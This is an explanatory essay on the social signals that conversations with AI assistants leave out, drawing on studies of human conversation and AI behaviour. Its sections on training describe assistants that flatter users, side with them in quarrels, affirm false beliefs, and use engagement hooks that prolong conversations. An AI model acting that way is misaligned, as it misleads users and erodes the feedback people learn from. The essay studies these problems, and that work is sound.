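# The social signals that conversations with AI leave out

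## The signals people give each other and what a chatbot does instead

People in conversation constantly adjust to each other. A tired listener gives shorter answers, a listener who disagrees frowns or objects, and eventually someone needs to sleep. These reactions are regulatory social signals, which show a person how others are taking their conduct, or what burden it places on them, and so lead the person to adjust it. An assistant, meaning a general-purpose conversational AI such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, gives few of these signals. AI companions, which people use mainly as friends, partners or confidants, sometimes display tiredness or need, but these are simulated signals, meaning displays of a state or limit that the machine is not known to have. Psychologists, linguists and computer scientists have begun to study what happens when people do more of their talking with AI.

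Suppose a woman has been passed over for a promotion. She has told a close friend about it four times, and at dinner she tells her again. The friend listens but says little more than "mm" and "yeah, awful". She pauses, looks down at her plate, then asks about the holiday. When the woman returns to the story, the friend points out, a little sharply, that the other candidate had six more years in the job. At ten, the friend says she has an early shift and asks if they can talk tomorrow.

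At home the woman types the story into a chatbot, which replies within seconds in several paragraphs. It acknowledges her hurt, agrees that the decision sounds unfair, suggests what she might tell the manager and finally offers to draft the email. It may add that the manager could have had reasons. If she types the story again at two in the morning, the reply will be about as long and as warm. If she opens a new conversation without a memory feature switched on, the chatbot has no access to the earlier tellings.

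### Four signals

Listening is tiring because following a story and finding something kind to say take attention and patience. Speakers learn that both are limited when a listener gives short replies, yawns or asks "can we talk tomorrow?" Fatigue also sets in online. *Understanding University Students' Experiences, Perceptions, and Attitudes Toward Peers*, which draws on a survey and interviews, found that students who kept seeing a friend's unhappy posts grew tired of them and became less easily alarmed. One participant thought that such repetition would "mute the signal". People also anticipate a listener's fatigue before anyone shows it. For *Survivors' experiences of informal social support in coping and recovering*, researchers interviewed people who had lived through the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Sixteen were reluctant to talk about it or seek support, and eleven said they did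 not want to burden or upset family and friends. Fatigue therefore restrains people who badly need to speak as well as people repeating an old grievance.

An assistant doesn't tire in this way over an evening. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) notes that assistants get worse at their tasks in long conversations. But users see this decline as poorer work and have no reason to read it as weariness with the subject.

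Awkwardness arises when a remark leaves the listener without an easy next move, for example because it was too intimate or too boastful. People signal it largely through timing and facial expressions. *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* puts the usual gap between two speakers at about 200 milliseconds, so short that people have to predict the end of the other's turn and plan their own in advance. A longer silence therefore stands out, and between strangers it tends to suggest disagreement or discomfort. Grace, a student quoted in *When Politics Gets Personal*, described a look she takes as a cue to drop a political argument. Another student, Andrew, shrugs or rolls his eyes to signal the same thing. An assistant's pauses depend on how much computation a reply needs and how busy the company's servers are, so users can't tell from them how a remark was received.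 The assistant also can't look away, and it seldom changes the subject.

People disapprove when what someone says or does conflicts with what they think is true or decent. The speaker learns from a frown or an objection that at least one other person sees the matter differently. If a friend cools, answering messages more slowly for a week, the speaker also learns that the friendship itself may suffer. Assistants do correct factual errors, though not reliably, but in personal quarrels they tend to side with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research in which models validated both sides of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective the user presented. The manager in the story above could well have received sympathy too if he had typed his own account that same night. An assistant also doesn't cool, and greets the user as warmly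 as before, whatever the user wrote yesterday.

Unlike the other signals, limits on availability need not have anything to do with the speaker's conduct. The friend has to sleep, work and see other people. When the friend leaves, the woman learns that others also need the friend's time, and she gets a night to think or a reason to ring someone else. An assistant answers at any hour. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of assistants' conduct, counts phrases such as "I'm always here for you" as engagement hooks, which are tactics that prolong a conversation or encourage return visits beyond what the user asked for. Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius, in *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*, describe the worry that a flattering companion could lead people to stop seeking other people's feedback at all.

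A chatbot never has to leave, so it is up to the user to end the conversation. Users usually do so without saying goodbye. In three collections of chatbot conversations reported in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations, though they did so in more than half of the most engaged ones.

People send these signals faintly, often out of politeness, and the other person often misses them, so the assistant should not be compared with an ideal friend who notices every yawn. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni and his colleagues studied 932 conversations between pairs of people, and only about 2% ended when both wanted them to, as the Harvard Gazette (2021) reported. Some ran too long and others stopped too soon. *Pandora's Box* (2021), a short journal summary of the same research, adds that the pairs included intimates as well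 as strangers, so closeness does not solve the problem.

### What a signal can do

A signal can inform someone, have unpleasant consequences for them, and end the exchange. The friend's "can we talk tomorrow?" does all three. It signals to the woman that her friend has had enough for tonight. She loses the listener she wanted and probably feels some embarrassment. The conversation also ends, whether or not she has taken the hint.

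Other reactions do less. A frown informs the speaker and stings, but she can carry on talking. When a phone battery dies, the call ends, but she learns nothing about herself. If a chatbot remarked that she had raised the same grievance several times this week, the remark would inform her, barely sting, and leave her free to continue. A machine might do one of these jobs well and have no honest way of doing another, which matters to anyone trying to restore a missing signal. To be informative, a reaction must also be contingent, meaning that it varies with what the person did. If a friend yawned at every story, the speaker couldn't learn from the yawns which stories were boring.

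### Why assistants lack the signals

Part of the explanation is physical. Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025) stress in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* that speaking and understanding in human conversation draw on limited mental resources in real time. An assistant has no body that tires. Its replies use computing time and electricity, but the company pays for these and spreads the bill over all its users. Someone typing at two in the morning sees a flat subscription price or no price. The company also runs many copies of the model at once, so a long conversation with one user doesn't visibly take time away from anyone else.

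Text also leaves out gaze, posture and yawns. Voice modes bring back tone and some timing, but voice alone still leaves out facial expressions.

The remaining cause is training, which most directly affects disapproval. Developers begin with a model that predicts text. They have it write several answers to the same prompt and ask human raters which is better. They use many such choices to build a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. A common formula for fitting the scores, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher. Finally, the developers adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This procedure is called reinforcement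 learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

If raters like agreement, answers that agree with the user get higher scores. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to affirm what users say or do whether or not that is warranted. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a narrower version that is easier to measure, endorsing a false belief. In the paper's idealised model, the last training step multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours higher scores, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a model affirms a user's mistake in 20% of its answers, and every affirming answer scores one point more than every correction. With β at 1, the odds of affirmation rise from 0.25 to 0.68, and the share of affirming answers doubles to about 40%. If the corrections had scored higher,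 the same training would have made the model more truthful.

The outcome therefore depends on how replies are scored, which Shapira and his co-authors measured. They took factual questions, added pressure from a user who held a wrong answer or doubted a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the correcting replies a higher average score on most questions, but favored the agreeing replies on roughly 30–40%. When the team had a model write several replies and kept only the top-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of replies on the questions where agreement scored higher, and fell on the others. Unlike these questions, a grievance about a promotion has no right answer, so a rater has little to go on except how the reply feels.

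Raters may reward agreement because they prefer a reply that is supportive and saves the user's face, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest where the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, though they did not test this. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) proposes that a rating mixes two complaints, one about wrong content and one about social discomfort, and that training cannot separate them. No experiment has tested this hypothesis so far. If it is right, it would explain much of why the signals are missing, because awkwardness and disapproval are uncomfortable and raters would mark them down along with the errors. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become excessively flattering. Researchers have also run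 trials on how agreeable replies affect the people who receive them.

### Telephone calls, human and simulated

Developers train language models on large amounts of human writing, including dialogue, so a model might produce the missing signals when asked to play an ordinary person. Mayor and colleagues tested this with Switchboard, a collection of some 2,500 American telephone calls in which strangers discussed a set topic. They sampled 200 calls and had each of four models write 200 of its own, on the same topics and with speakers of the same age, gender and education. GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 each did this under two sets of instructions, while Vicuna and Wayfarer, two smaller open models, did it under one.

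| Source of the calls | Words per turn, main part | Words per turn, closing | Calls with a closing, of about 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Switchboard) | 14 | 5 | all, by selection |
| GPT-4 | 53–56 | 29–38 | 136 and 196 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 78–84 | 54–56 | 158 and 167 |
| Vicuna | 17 | 9 | 191 |
| Wayfarer | 19 | 12 | 200 |

Mayor and colleagues trace turn length to the signals people give each other. Human turns stay short because speakers can plan only so much at a time and listeners keep reacting. Few people could produce 80-word turns again and again, and few listeners would put up with them. People said "uh-huh" about once per hundred words, while most of the models hardly ever did, and when they did, they tended to go straight on into a full turn. In one GPT-4 set, 24% of turns opened with "absolutely".

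The human and simulated closings differ in content as well as length. Saying that you want to stop risks offending the other person, so people typically exchange an "okay" or two to check that both are ready, and if they give a reason, it is usually something outside the conversation. "Okay" appeared in 83% of the human closings and in almost none of the simulated ones. The simulated speakers instead gushed about how much they had enjoyed the call, and they often turned a polite "talk soon" into an actual appointment.

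The missing closings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers had told the models to keep going for 50 turns and not to wind up early. The two small models came closer to the human pattern, perhaps because they wrote each call in one go. Writing both halves of a telephone call is also different from answering a user. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) covers real exchanges between people and models in eight languages. The models adapted too much to the user's wording, while people adjusted to the models about as much as they adjust to each other, which suggests that people bring their ordinary conversational habits to these exchanges.

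Researchers have also tested whether models know when to end a conversation. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) asked assistants to play the user and checked whether they ended conversations where the real users had. On a scale to 100 that penalises both missed and premature endings, the assistants scored at most about 15, while a model trained on the users' side of real conversations scored 63.5. The researchers attribute the low scores to the assistant role remaining ingrained even when a prompt assigns the user's role. In the newer tests by Gul and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol ended 49.8% of its conversations, and other assistants ended between 22% and 91%. Much of this gain probably comes from the change of measure, because the newer tests count whether the model ended the conversation, regardless of when. A small Llama model from 2024 managed 48.5% on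 the newer tests, though a close relative had scored under 4 on the earlier test.

Language models also leave out much of the disagreement in real conversation when they simulate it. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 continue 300 real meetings and debates. An AI judge, which agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another, rated the real continuations 5.7 out of 10 for collaborativeness and the simulated ones 8.6 to 9.9. The simulated continuations contained almost no interruptions, evasive answers or stubborn disagreement. When the researchers asked for such behaviour at the rate found in the preceding talk, Claude Opus 4 produced too much of it and its score fell below 2. So current models can produce friction when asked, but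 they are poor at judging how much a situation calls for. A friend's frown is worth attending to mostly because the friend has made that judgement.

### Limits that assistants do have

Developers train assistants to refuse some requests, and a refusal is a real signal because it depends on what the user asked, withholds something, and usually comes with a reason. But refusals concern dangerous or forbidden content, and a fifth account of a lost promotion contains neither. Many services also cap the number of messages a user may send in a given period. A cap ends the exchange and inconveniences the user, but it would have done so at the same point if she had spent the evening on tax questions. A very long conversation eventually reaches the context limit, the maximum amount of text that a model can take in at once, and the user must then start again or accept that the system drops or condenses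 the earlier part. Of these common limits, only refusal responds to what the user has said, so a user who reaches her message cap doesn't learn how her story sounds the fifth time. Anthropic's Claude has gone further in some conversations by suggesting that users rest or by ending the exchange itself.

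## Why losing the signals might matter: the theories and their critics

Researchers have several reasons to think people lose something important when a listener never tires or objects. Some concern how people learn, and others concern the value of effort, the fear of embarrassment or what another person gives up to listen. All of these arguments rest on premises that could be false, and some of what people teach each other through frowns and silences isn't worth learning.

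### Learning from reactions

Contingency is how far a reaction depends on what the person did. A simple way to measure it is to compare how often the reaction follows different kinds of behaviour. Suppose a teenager's friends wince at 70% of his cruel jokes and 10% of his harmless ones. The gap of 60 percentage points lets him work out which jokes hurt. If a chatbot shows amusement at 95% of both, the gap is zero, and he can't learn which jokes hurt from its reactions, however many he tells.

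Compton and Nagendran (2026), in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, argue that people learn social skills from reactions like these winces. They draw on the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied how an action's consequences make someone more or less likely to repeat it. They also claim that assistants trained on raters' preferences approve of far too much. They conclude that someone who practises mainly on an assistant will learn less about how to apologise, disagree or confide in people. They worry most about adolescents, who are still learning to handle conflict and rejection. They don't object to warmth, because praise for a good apology also teaches something, as long as a bad apology wouldn't have received the same praise.

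In their example, a user tells an AI, "You didn't do a good job on that." A sycophantic assistant agrees, says it should have done better and thanks the user for pointing it out. A contingent assistant says it is open to improving but that "not a good job" is hard to act on, and asks what didn't work. Many colleagues would respond similarly, so the user gets some practice in giving criticism that people can use. This practice is gentler than criticizing a colleague, who might also sulk.

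To produce such replies, Compton and Nagendran propose adding a second model, the "social consequence model", to the one that writes. The writing model would draft several replies, and the second model would predict their effects on people, such as making someone defensive or helping to repair a quarrel. The system would choose a draft partly based on those predictions. Developers would train the second model on conversations labeled with how each speaker affected the other. They would also have to score whole conversations, which Compton and Nagendran picture as a series of hidden states, such as trust and resistance, that each turn can shift. A correction that annoys the user at first could then still score well if the user became more open ten turns later. The proposal is a sketch, with no working system or experiment.

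A reaction isn't worth learning from just because it is contingent on what the speaker does. If classmates laugh whenever a boy stammers, he learns to keep quiet. Reactions also vary with the listener's mood, and someone who slept badly may frown at a good story. A speaker can allow for moods by talking to many people. In *The Flip Side of Interacting for too Long With a Chatbot?* (2025), Raicu recommends partner-dancing classes in which people switch every few minutes and have to adjust to each new partner. A dancer who has stumbled with ten partners can probably tell whose fault it was, which she couldn't do after stumbling with only one. Talking to many people doesn't help, however, if they all share the same prejudice.

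Compton and Nagendran see a similar danger in their own proposal, since a model could mistake another culture's way of talking for rudeness. It could also criticise too much, or users could learn to please it instead of getting on better with people. Researchers could test for this last problem by comparing people who practise with a contingent assistant to people who practise with an approving one. If the theory is right, the first group should become better at judging how their remarks affect others. If they improve only in conversations with the assistant, the theory's main prediction is wrong.

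### Friction and loneliness

In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) argue more broadly that some difficulty is good for people in itself. They propose that friction, meaning effort, delay or resistance, helps most in moderate amounts. With too little, people learn little and take little pride in the result, while too much overwhelms them. Most of their evidence comes from intellectual work. Adding friction to a pointless task makes people see more purpose in it, and people who struggle to recall material remember it better later. They also extend the argument to relationships, arguing that friendships deepen when people cope with friends who disagree, disappoint and need help at inconvenient moments. However, they cite no experiment in which a friendship improved because it had become harder.

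They also argue that loneliness is itself a useful signal, like hunger or pain. Being cut off from others hurts, and the hurt drives people to text a friend, accept an invitation or face a difficult conversation. An AI companion may ease the hurt without restoring the connection, so the person stays at home. Bloom (2025), in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem*, had already described loneliness as corrective feedback, because it makes people ask what they are doing to drive others away. He suggests that a woman whose friends don't share her passion for Italian futurism may need to explain it differently or talk about it less.

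The signal is useful only to people who can act on it. Zohar and colleagues imagine an 85-year-old widow without family or friends, and think it would be cruel to deny her an AI companion. Bloom, who had earlier co-written a paper in praise of empathic AI, makes the same exception for elderly and cognitively impaired people. They worry most about adolescents, who have the opportunity to make friends and the most to learn from trying.

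The argument assumes that AI relieves loneliness, but the evidence is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, daily texting with an AI companion helped less than daily texting with a randomly chosen peer, though the peers had first met briefly in person. *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of Interaction Frequency with AI on College Students* (2025) proposes that standardised replies disappoint people who are looking for understanding, and so leave them lonelier. If so, AI doesn't remove the signal, and the harm must come about in some other way. Both effects could also occur in the same person, who might feel less lonely after a conversation but lonelier by the end of the year.

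Zohar and colleagues acknowledge that washing machines and spellcheckers also remove effort, and few people want to give those up. They reply that AI is the first technology to take over creative work so directly, and that it removes useful difficulty along with the tedious kind. This argument applies better to essay writing than to friendship, because lonely people turned to novels and television for company long before chatbots. For friendship, a more relevant difference is the effect on loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that meta-analyses found no conclusive evidence that earlier technologies reliably reduced it. If those technologies didn't relieve loneliness, they couldn't have removed the motive to seek company.

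People have had similar fears about new media since antiquity. In Plato's telling, King Thamus warned that writing would weaken memory. An essay in The Baffler argues that he had a point, since modern readers probably have weaker memories than people in oral cultures did, though hardly anyone would give up writing for a better memory. Critics of AI could likewise be right that something is lost but wrong that people are worse off overall. To test the loneliness argument, researchers would have to measure both feelings and behaviour. The argument would fail if people with an AI companion felt less lonely and still saw friends as often as before.

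### Embarrassment and acceptance

The sociologist Erving Goffman studied how people protect one another's dignity in conversation. In *Interaction Ritual* (1967), he calls the favourable image that a person claims in an encounter their "face". At dinner, the woman presents herself as a strong candidate whom the company treated unfairly, and her friend goes along with this. Goffman writes that face is "only on loan", because others can stop going along with it. When the friend mentions the other candidate's six extra years, the woman can no longer keep up that image and is embarrassed.

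Goffman thought embarrassment did some good. When a speaker's claim fails, blushing or stumbling over her words shows that the failure bothers her, and so that she may do better another time. The listener may feel embarrassed too, since a tactful person would have spared her. Both therefore have reason to avoid this, the speaker by claiming less and the listener by being careful. Goffman also observed that people feel free to make grand claims to those they will never deal with again, because they won't have to face them when the claims collapse. People talking to a chatbot without memory are in that position in every conversation. If this reasoning applies to chatbots, we should expect people who rehearse their stories with one to make bolder claims to friends and colleagues, and to embarrass themselves more often. Goffman wanted researchers to find out what would happen to a social system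 without embarrassment.

Goffman's essays, however, give little support to the idea that people normally tell each other the truth. He thought polite conversation depends on "temporary lip service" to judgements the participants don't share. People also protect the powerful more carefully, and a sycophantic chatbot extends that treatment to everyone. Goffman quotes a British civil servant's cynical rule that nobody need consider a junior clerk's feelings when removing him, while those of a Permanent Secretary, who heads a department, are a main consideration. Bloom mentions a memoir in which Meta employees let Mark Zuckerberg win at games.

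Embarrassment also falls on people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who doesn't meet a society's standards of appearance or ability can feel compromised in every encounter and, in Goffman's phrase, "truly wears the leper's bell". Such a person may have good reason to prefer a listener that doesn't judge, and some users report this benefit. *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency* (2026) offers a reply from clinical psychology, where "safety behaviour" means avoidance that brings relief but keeps a fear alive. A student who always asks an AI instead of the instructor never finds out that criticism is bearable. This reply works when the criticism is bearable, but it is much weaker for a student whose classmates actually mock her.

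Goffman's ideas are hard to test, partly because he left most of his new terms undefined, as Scheff points out in *Concepts and Concept Formation* (2006). The psychologist Mark Leary gives a more definite account of why other people's reactions matter so much. In *Making Sense of Self-Esteem* (1999), he describes self-esteem as a "sociometer", a gauge of how much others value their relationship with us. Early humans who belonged to a group were more likely to survive, so people may have evolved a way to notice when they were at risk of rejection. On this theory, signs of rejection lower self-esteem, which feels bad and prompts the person to repair the relationship. This would explain why a failure hurts more when others know about it. It would also explain why even the possibility of rejection can lower self-esteem, since a warning is most useful before the relationship is damaged.

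The effect of a chatbot's praise then depends on whether the gauge responds to it. If it does, the woman could keep feeling valued while her friend loses patience. If it doesn't, the praise is harmless on this theory, but also useless as comfort. *Longitudinal effects of social media feedback on psychological distress in young adults* (2026) applies sociometer theory to likes and comments, but those come from people. Even with feedback from people, the gauge isn't very accurate. *Characterizing socially avoidant and affiliative responses to social exclusion* cites a study in which people with high self-esteem consistently overestimated how much positive feedback they received, while those with low self-esteem were generally accurate.

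*Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders* (Mahadevan, Gregg and colleagues, 2016) reviews the research on Leary's theory. It finds good evidence that self-esteem rises and falls with acceptance, but mixed evidence that a fall prompts people to try to regain acceptance. After exclusion, people report more interest in making new friends and conform more to others' opinions. But they also disparage those who excluded them, feel less empathy and become more aggressive. These findings count against the loneliness argument too, because it also assumes that social pain drives people towards others.

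Mahadevan and colleagues propose that self-regard also tracks status and adjusts how assertively a person behaves. They compare this to poker, in which players raise on a good hand and fold on a bad one. In two large surveys, the correlations consistently fitted this "hierometer" theory but only partly fitted Leary's, though correlations can't establish causation. The theories predict different effects of flattery. Under Leary's, a chatbot that makes the woman feel better liked may lead her to overlook her friend's impatience. Under the hierometer theory, a chatbot that makes her feel more important may lead her to pick a fight with a manager who had good reasons for his choice.

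### What a listener's time tells the speaker

A friend who stays late also gives the speaker information, because she gives up her evening to do it. The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued in 1975 that animals can rely on signals that burden the sender or are hard to fake. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) applies the idea to warm messages. Readers judged the sender to be less warm when a message was labeled as written with AI help, and the paper suggests that they missed the effort that normally shows the feeling is sincere.

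Suppose the woman doesn't know whether her friend thinks the lost promotion is serious, and puts the chance at 50%. The friend has work in the morning. She stays past ten on 80% of evenings if she thinks the matter serious, and on 20% if she doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, says how much the woman should learn when her friend stays:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of staying if serious ÷ chance of staying if not)

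The woman is initially 50% confident that her friend takes the matter seriously. A friend who does would stay 80% of the time, and one who doesn't would stay 20% of the time. If the friend stays, her confidence rises to 80%, and if the friend leaves, it drops to 20%. A chatbot stays whether or not it takes the matter seriously, so her confidence remains at 50% however long they talk. The same would be true with a human listener who never left.

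Real listeners also leave for reasons that have nothing to do with the speaker, such as tiredness or a bad mood, and this makes their leaving harder to interpret. Suppose that on half of all evenings, at random, the friend has to go home whatever she thinks. She now stays on 40% of evenings if she thinks the matter serious and on 10% if she doesn't. The ratio is still 4, so her staying is as informative as before. Her leaving is much less informative, and lowers the woman's confidence only to 40%. Politeness makes staying less informative. If the friend stays out of good manners on half of all evenings, her staying raises the woman's confidence only to 60%.

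People seem to care whether a reply comes from a person. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants read AI-written replies labelled as written by either a human or AI. Participants found the same words less empathetic and supportive when they believed an AI had written them. According to ScienceBlog, they would even wait days or weeks for a human's reply. This fits the scarcity argument, but participants might equally have thought that only a human could feel anything for them, however much time or effort the reply took.

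Another set of experiments fits the argument less well. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between truthfully labelled human and AI replies. In the first three studies participants chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies higher and thought more effort had gone into them. The more effort participants saw in a reply, the more heard they felt. They seem to have judged effort from the text itself, since the AI spent none of the scarce time a person would have. But the comparison was weak in the first two studies, where the human replies came from five research assistants who had each written 40 replies to imaginary situations. When the third study used human replies selected for quality, the AI's lead in rated empathy shrank from 0.83 to 0.18 points.

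Text can therefore seem to have taken effort when it didn't. In *Appropriateness of Empathy in AI*, Juan, Wang and Lee (2026) propose estimating the "signal cost" of a chatbot's empathy from features such as emotional richness and how closely a reply fits the user's situation. These features take effort for a person to produce but almost none for a model, so they measure how much effort a reply appears to have taken.

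Scarcity also leaves many people with no attention at all. Bloom notes that there isn't enough money or manpower to give every lonely person a sympathetic listener day after day. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that tireless machines could take over some emotional work and save people's energy for occasions when it matters more. And the woman at two in the morning may only want help with an email, in which case it doesn't matter that the chatbot's patience proves nothing.

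### Displacement, expectations and skill

Most users still have other people to correct them. However much a chatbot flatters the woman at night, her friend can bring up the six years again at the next dinner. Bloom raises a similar objection to his own worry. He says that people with phones full of distractions still meet for drinks and go on dates, and that users can ask a chatbot for more pushback. The objection is strong if AI conversations add to human ones, but weaker if they replace them, which researchers call displacement. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact, particularly for users who already lack support, who also have the fewest people to correct them.

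A correlation between heavy chatbot use and isolation wouldn't show that the use causes the isolation, because isolated people have more reason to talk to a chatbot. Researchers would need to assign people at random to use an AI companion or not, and then count their calls and meetings with other people over several months. If those numbers held steady, the theories would be much weaker.

Users might also come to expect more of other people, even if they saw them as often as before. The woman's friend could begin to seem slow or grudging compared with a chatbot that always replies immediately with several kind paragraphs. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) reports a suggestion that constant validation gradually makes users prefer human company less. *Emotional AI and the rise of pseudo-intimacy* (2025) warns that people who deal mainly with validating machines may struggle to tolerate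 real relationships, but calls the existing findings on heavy use preliminary and short-term. In 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether people who had spent weeks with an agreeable assistant found their friends as satisfying as before, which would contradict the prediction.

Loss of skill is harder to detect, because people who can't tell when they are boring others won't report the problem in a survey. Bloom imagines a teenager who never learns to recognise boredom because his AI companion always seems captivated, and an adult who once knew how to apologise but loses the skill. If Compton and Nagendran are right about adolescence, the damage should be greater in teenagers. Researchers could test these skills by showing participants recordings of conversations and asking when the listener lost interest, or by having strangers judge the participants' apologies.

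*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* raises the possibility that working through relationship problems with a well-designed companion would instead make people more mature and skilful with each other. Researchers would therefore need to compare users of an approving assistant with users of one whose approval depends on their behaviour, and with people who use neither. If both groups of users lost skill equally, the cause would more likely be time away from people than the assistant's approval.

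## Experiments between people: removing, delaying or adding a signal

Long before chatbots, psychologists and economists experimented with the signals people give each other. They distracted listeners, delayed the audio on calls and let players in a money game express disapproval of each other. Most of these experiments measured how people felt or how well they talked. Few measured whether people then changed their behavior, which they must do for a signal to regulate them.

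### Telling a story to someone who isn't following

In *Listeners as Co-Narrators*, Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000) asked students to tell a stranger about a close call, such as a skiing accident. They sorted the listener's reactions into generic and specific responses. Generic responses, such as a nod, an "mhm" or the friend's "mm" at dinner, would suit almost any story, while specific responses, such as a wince or a gasp, fit only what the speaker has just said.

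The first experiment covered 39 pairs. In 29 of them, the listener followed the story, in some cases to summarise or retell it. In the other ten, the listener had to work out how many days remained until Christmas while the narrator talked. In the first minute, distracted listeners gave an average of 0.3 specific responses, compared with 3.8 from attentive listeners, and about half as many generic responses. Raters who could see only the narrator scored the storytelling 3.10 out of 5 with attentive listeners and 2.15 with distracted ones. Other raters, who read only plot summaries, found the two sets of stories equally promising. The difference in storytelling scores corresponds to an effect size, d, of about 1, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A d of 0.2 is usually called small.

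Those narrators knew about the counting, so they may have seen no point in telling the story well. Bavelas and her colleagues hid the task in a second experiment, with 24 pairs. Half the listeners counted the narrator's words that began with the letter t, pressing a button under the table for each one. They looked at the narrator and heard the words but didn't follow the story. They still gave generic responses at about 80% of the normal rate, but specific ones fell from 2.21 a minute to 0.08. The damage to the stories was greatest at the end, where narrators stopped abruptly, rambled, spoke in fits and starts, or explained why the danger had been real. Analysts counted 2.25 such faults per story, out of a possible three, compared with 0.40 when the listener was following. One skilled storyteller described a falling tree that clipped his foot as he ran. His listener nodded slightly and smiled.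 The storyteller soon broke off to say, "I don't know how exciting that is", and later explained again that there had been no escape route.

Stories told to a blank listener were no shorter in either experiment. Other studies that Bavelas and colleagues cite found effects in both directions. In one, people describing an experience that had made them proud or ashamed told shorter stories to a distracted listener. In others, people giving instructions over an intercom used more words when they heard less from the listener, or heard the responses after a delay. A speaker who gets no reaction may give up, or may assume that the point wasn't understood and repeat it.

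The experiments also leave open whether the missing winces caused the bad endings, because good reactions improve a story and a better story draws more reactions. The usual statistical method for tracing a chain of causes assumes that influence runs only one way, and the researchers concede that they couldn't support their causal reading statistically. Boudin, Rauzy and colleagues (2024) studied 30 more pairs in *The Distracted Ear*. Specific feedback was associated with better storytelling when it came from normal listeners, but with worse storytelling when it came from distracted ones. Perhaps distracted listeners gasp in the wrong places, in which case silence would help the narrator more than a reaction unrelated to the story.

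Some of what good listeners do can also be done in text. In *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers*, West, Huston and colleagues (2025) analysed ten-minute conversations between 300 students and trained partners. They counted how often each student asked a follow-up question or offered "verbal validation", which means paraphrasing the other person, showing understanding or offering support. Students who did more of this replied faster, and they, their partners and outside observers reported more connection. The link was less consistent in a second study, of brief small talk. The researchers only observed these behaviours, so friendlier people may simply listen this way more often and also connect more easily. But they cite other experiments that randomly assigned people to listen well or less well, in which speakers reported more shared warmth with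 the good listeners.

Chatbots routinely paraphrase, sympathise and ask follow-up questions, so on this evidence a user could easily feel that she had a good listener. A text chatbot can't gasp halfway through her message, because it shows no reaction until she sends it, though people who write letters have always managed without such reactions too.

### Four seconds of silence

Speakers also react when a reply comes late. In *Disrupting the flow* (2011), Koudenburg, Postmes and Gordijn had 102 students read a scene and imagine themselves as its narrator, who tells two fellow students that obese people should pay for two seats on the bus. In both versions the others carry on with the earlier topic, but in one there is first a brief silence in which one of them stirs her coffee. Students who read about the silence felt more rejected (3.07 versus 2.11 on a seven-point scale) and thought the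 group agreed less.

In a second experiment, 60 students put themselves in the place of Linda, a woman in a six-minute video who says that schools should fire any teacher who has sex with students. Some saw the conversation continue smoothly after her remark, and others saw four seconds of silence before it continued. A third group only read the script and looked at photographs of the speakers. The silence lowered the sense of belonging from 5.66 to 4.89 and raised the feeling of rejection from 1.90 to 2.80, an effect size (d) of about 0.8. Hardly anyone noticed the silence, and both video groups guessed that the others had taken a little over three seconds to respond, though one group had seen no such pause. Those who read the script felt about as accepted as those who saw the smooth version. People apparently assume that a conversation will flow, and feel less accepted when it doesn't.

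In *How do you express your disapproval without using words?*, Koudenburg counts a short silence among the subtle signals people use to learn whether others agree with them. The experiments support this with evidence about feelings. But the students only imagined themselves in the conversation, and nobody asked whether they would have softened Linda's opinion the next time.

Koudenburg, Postmes and Gordijn then studied live conversation in *Conversational Flow Promotes Solidarity* (2013). They had 36 pairs of strangers talk about holidays over headsets for five minutes, and secretly delayed the sound by one second during the second half for some pairs. These pairs felt less belonging, by 0.88 points on a nine-point scale. In a second experiment, with 130 students, the researchers warned some of the delayed pairs that the connection might be poor, but the warning made no difference. The delay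 had a smaller effect this time, and the effect was only marginally significant when the analysis included the non-native speakers, their partners and the few participants with extreme scores whom the researchers had excluded.

That experiment also had a group in which each person talked for two minutes while the other listened and could not respond. This comes closest to removing the signals entirely. People in these pairs felt less belonging, and less sense that the two of them thought alike, than people who had a real conversation, counting smooth and delayed conversations together.

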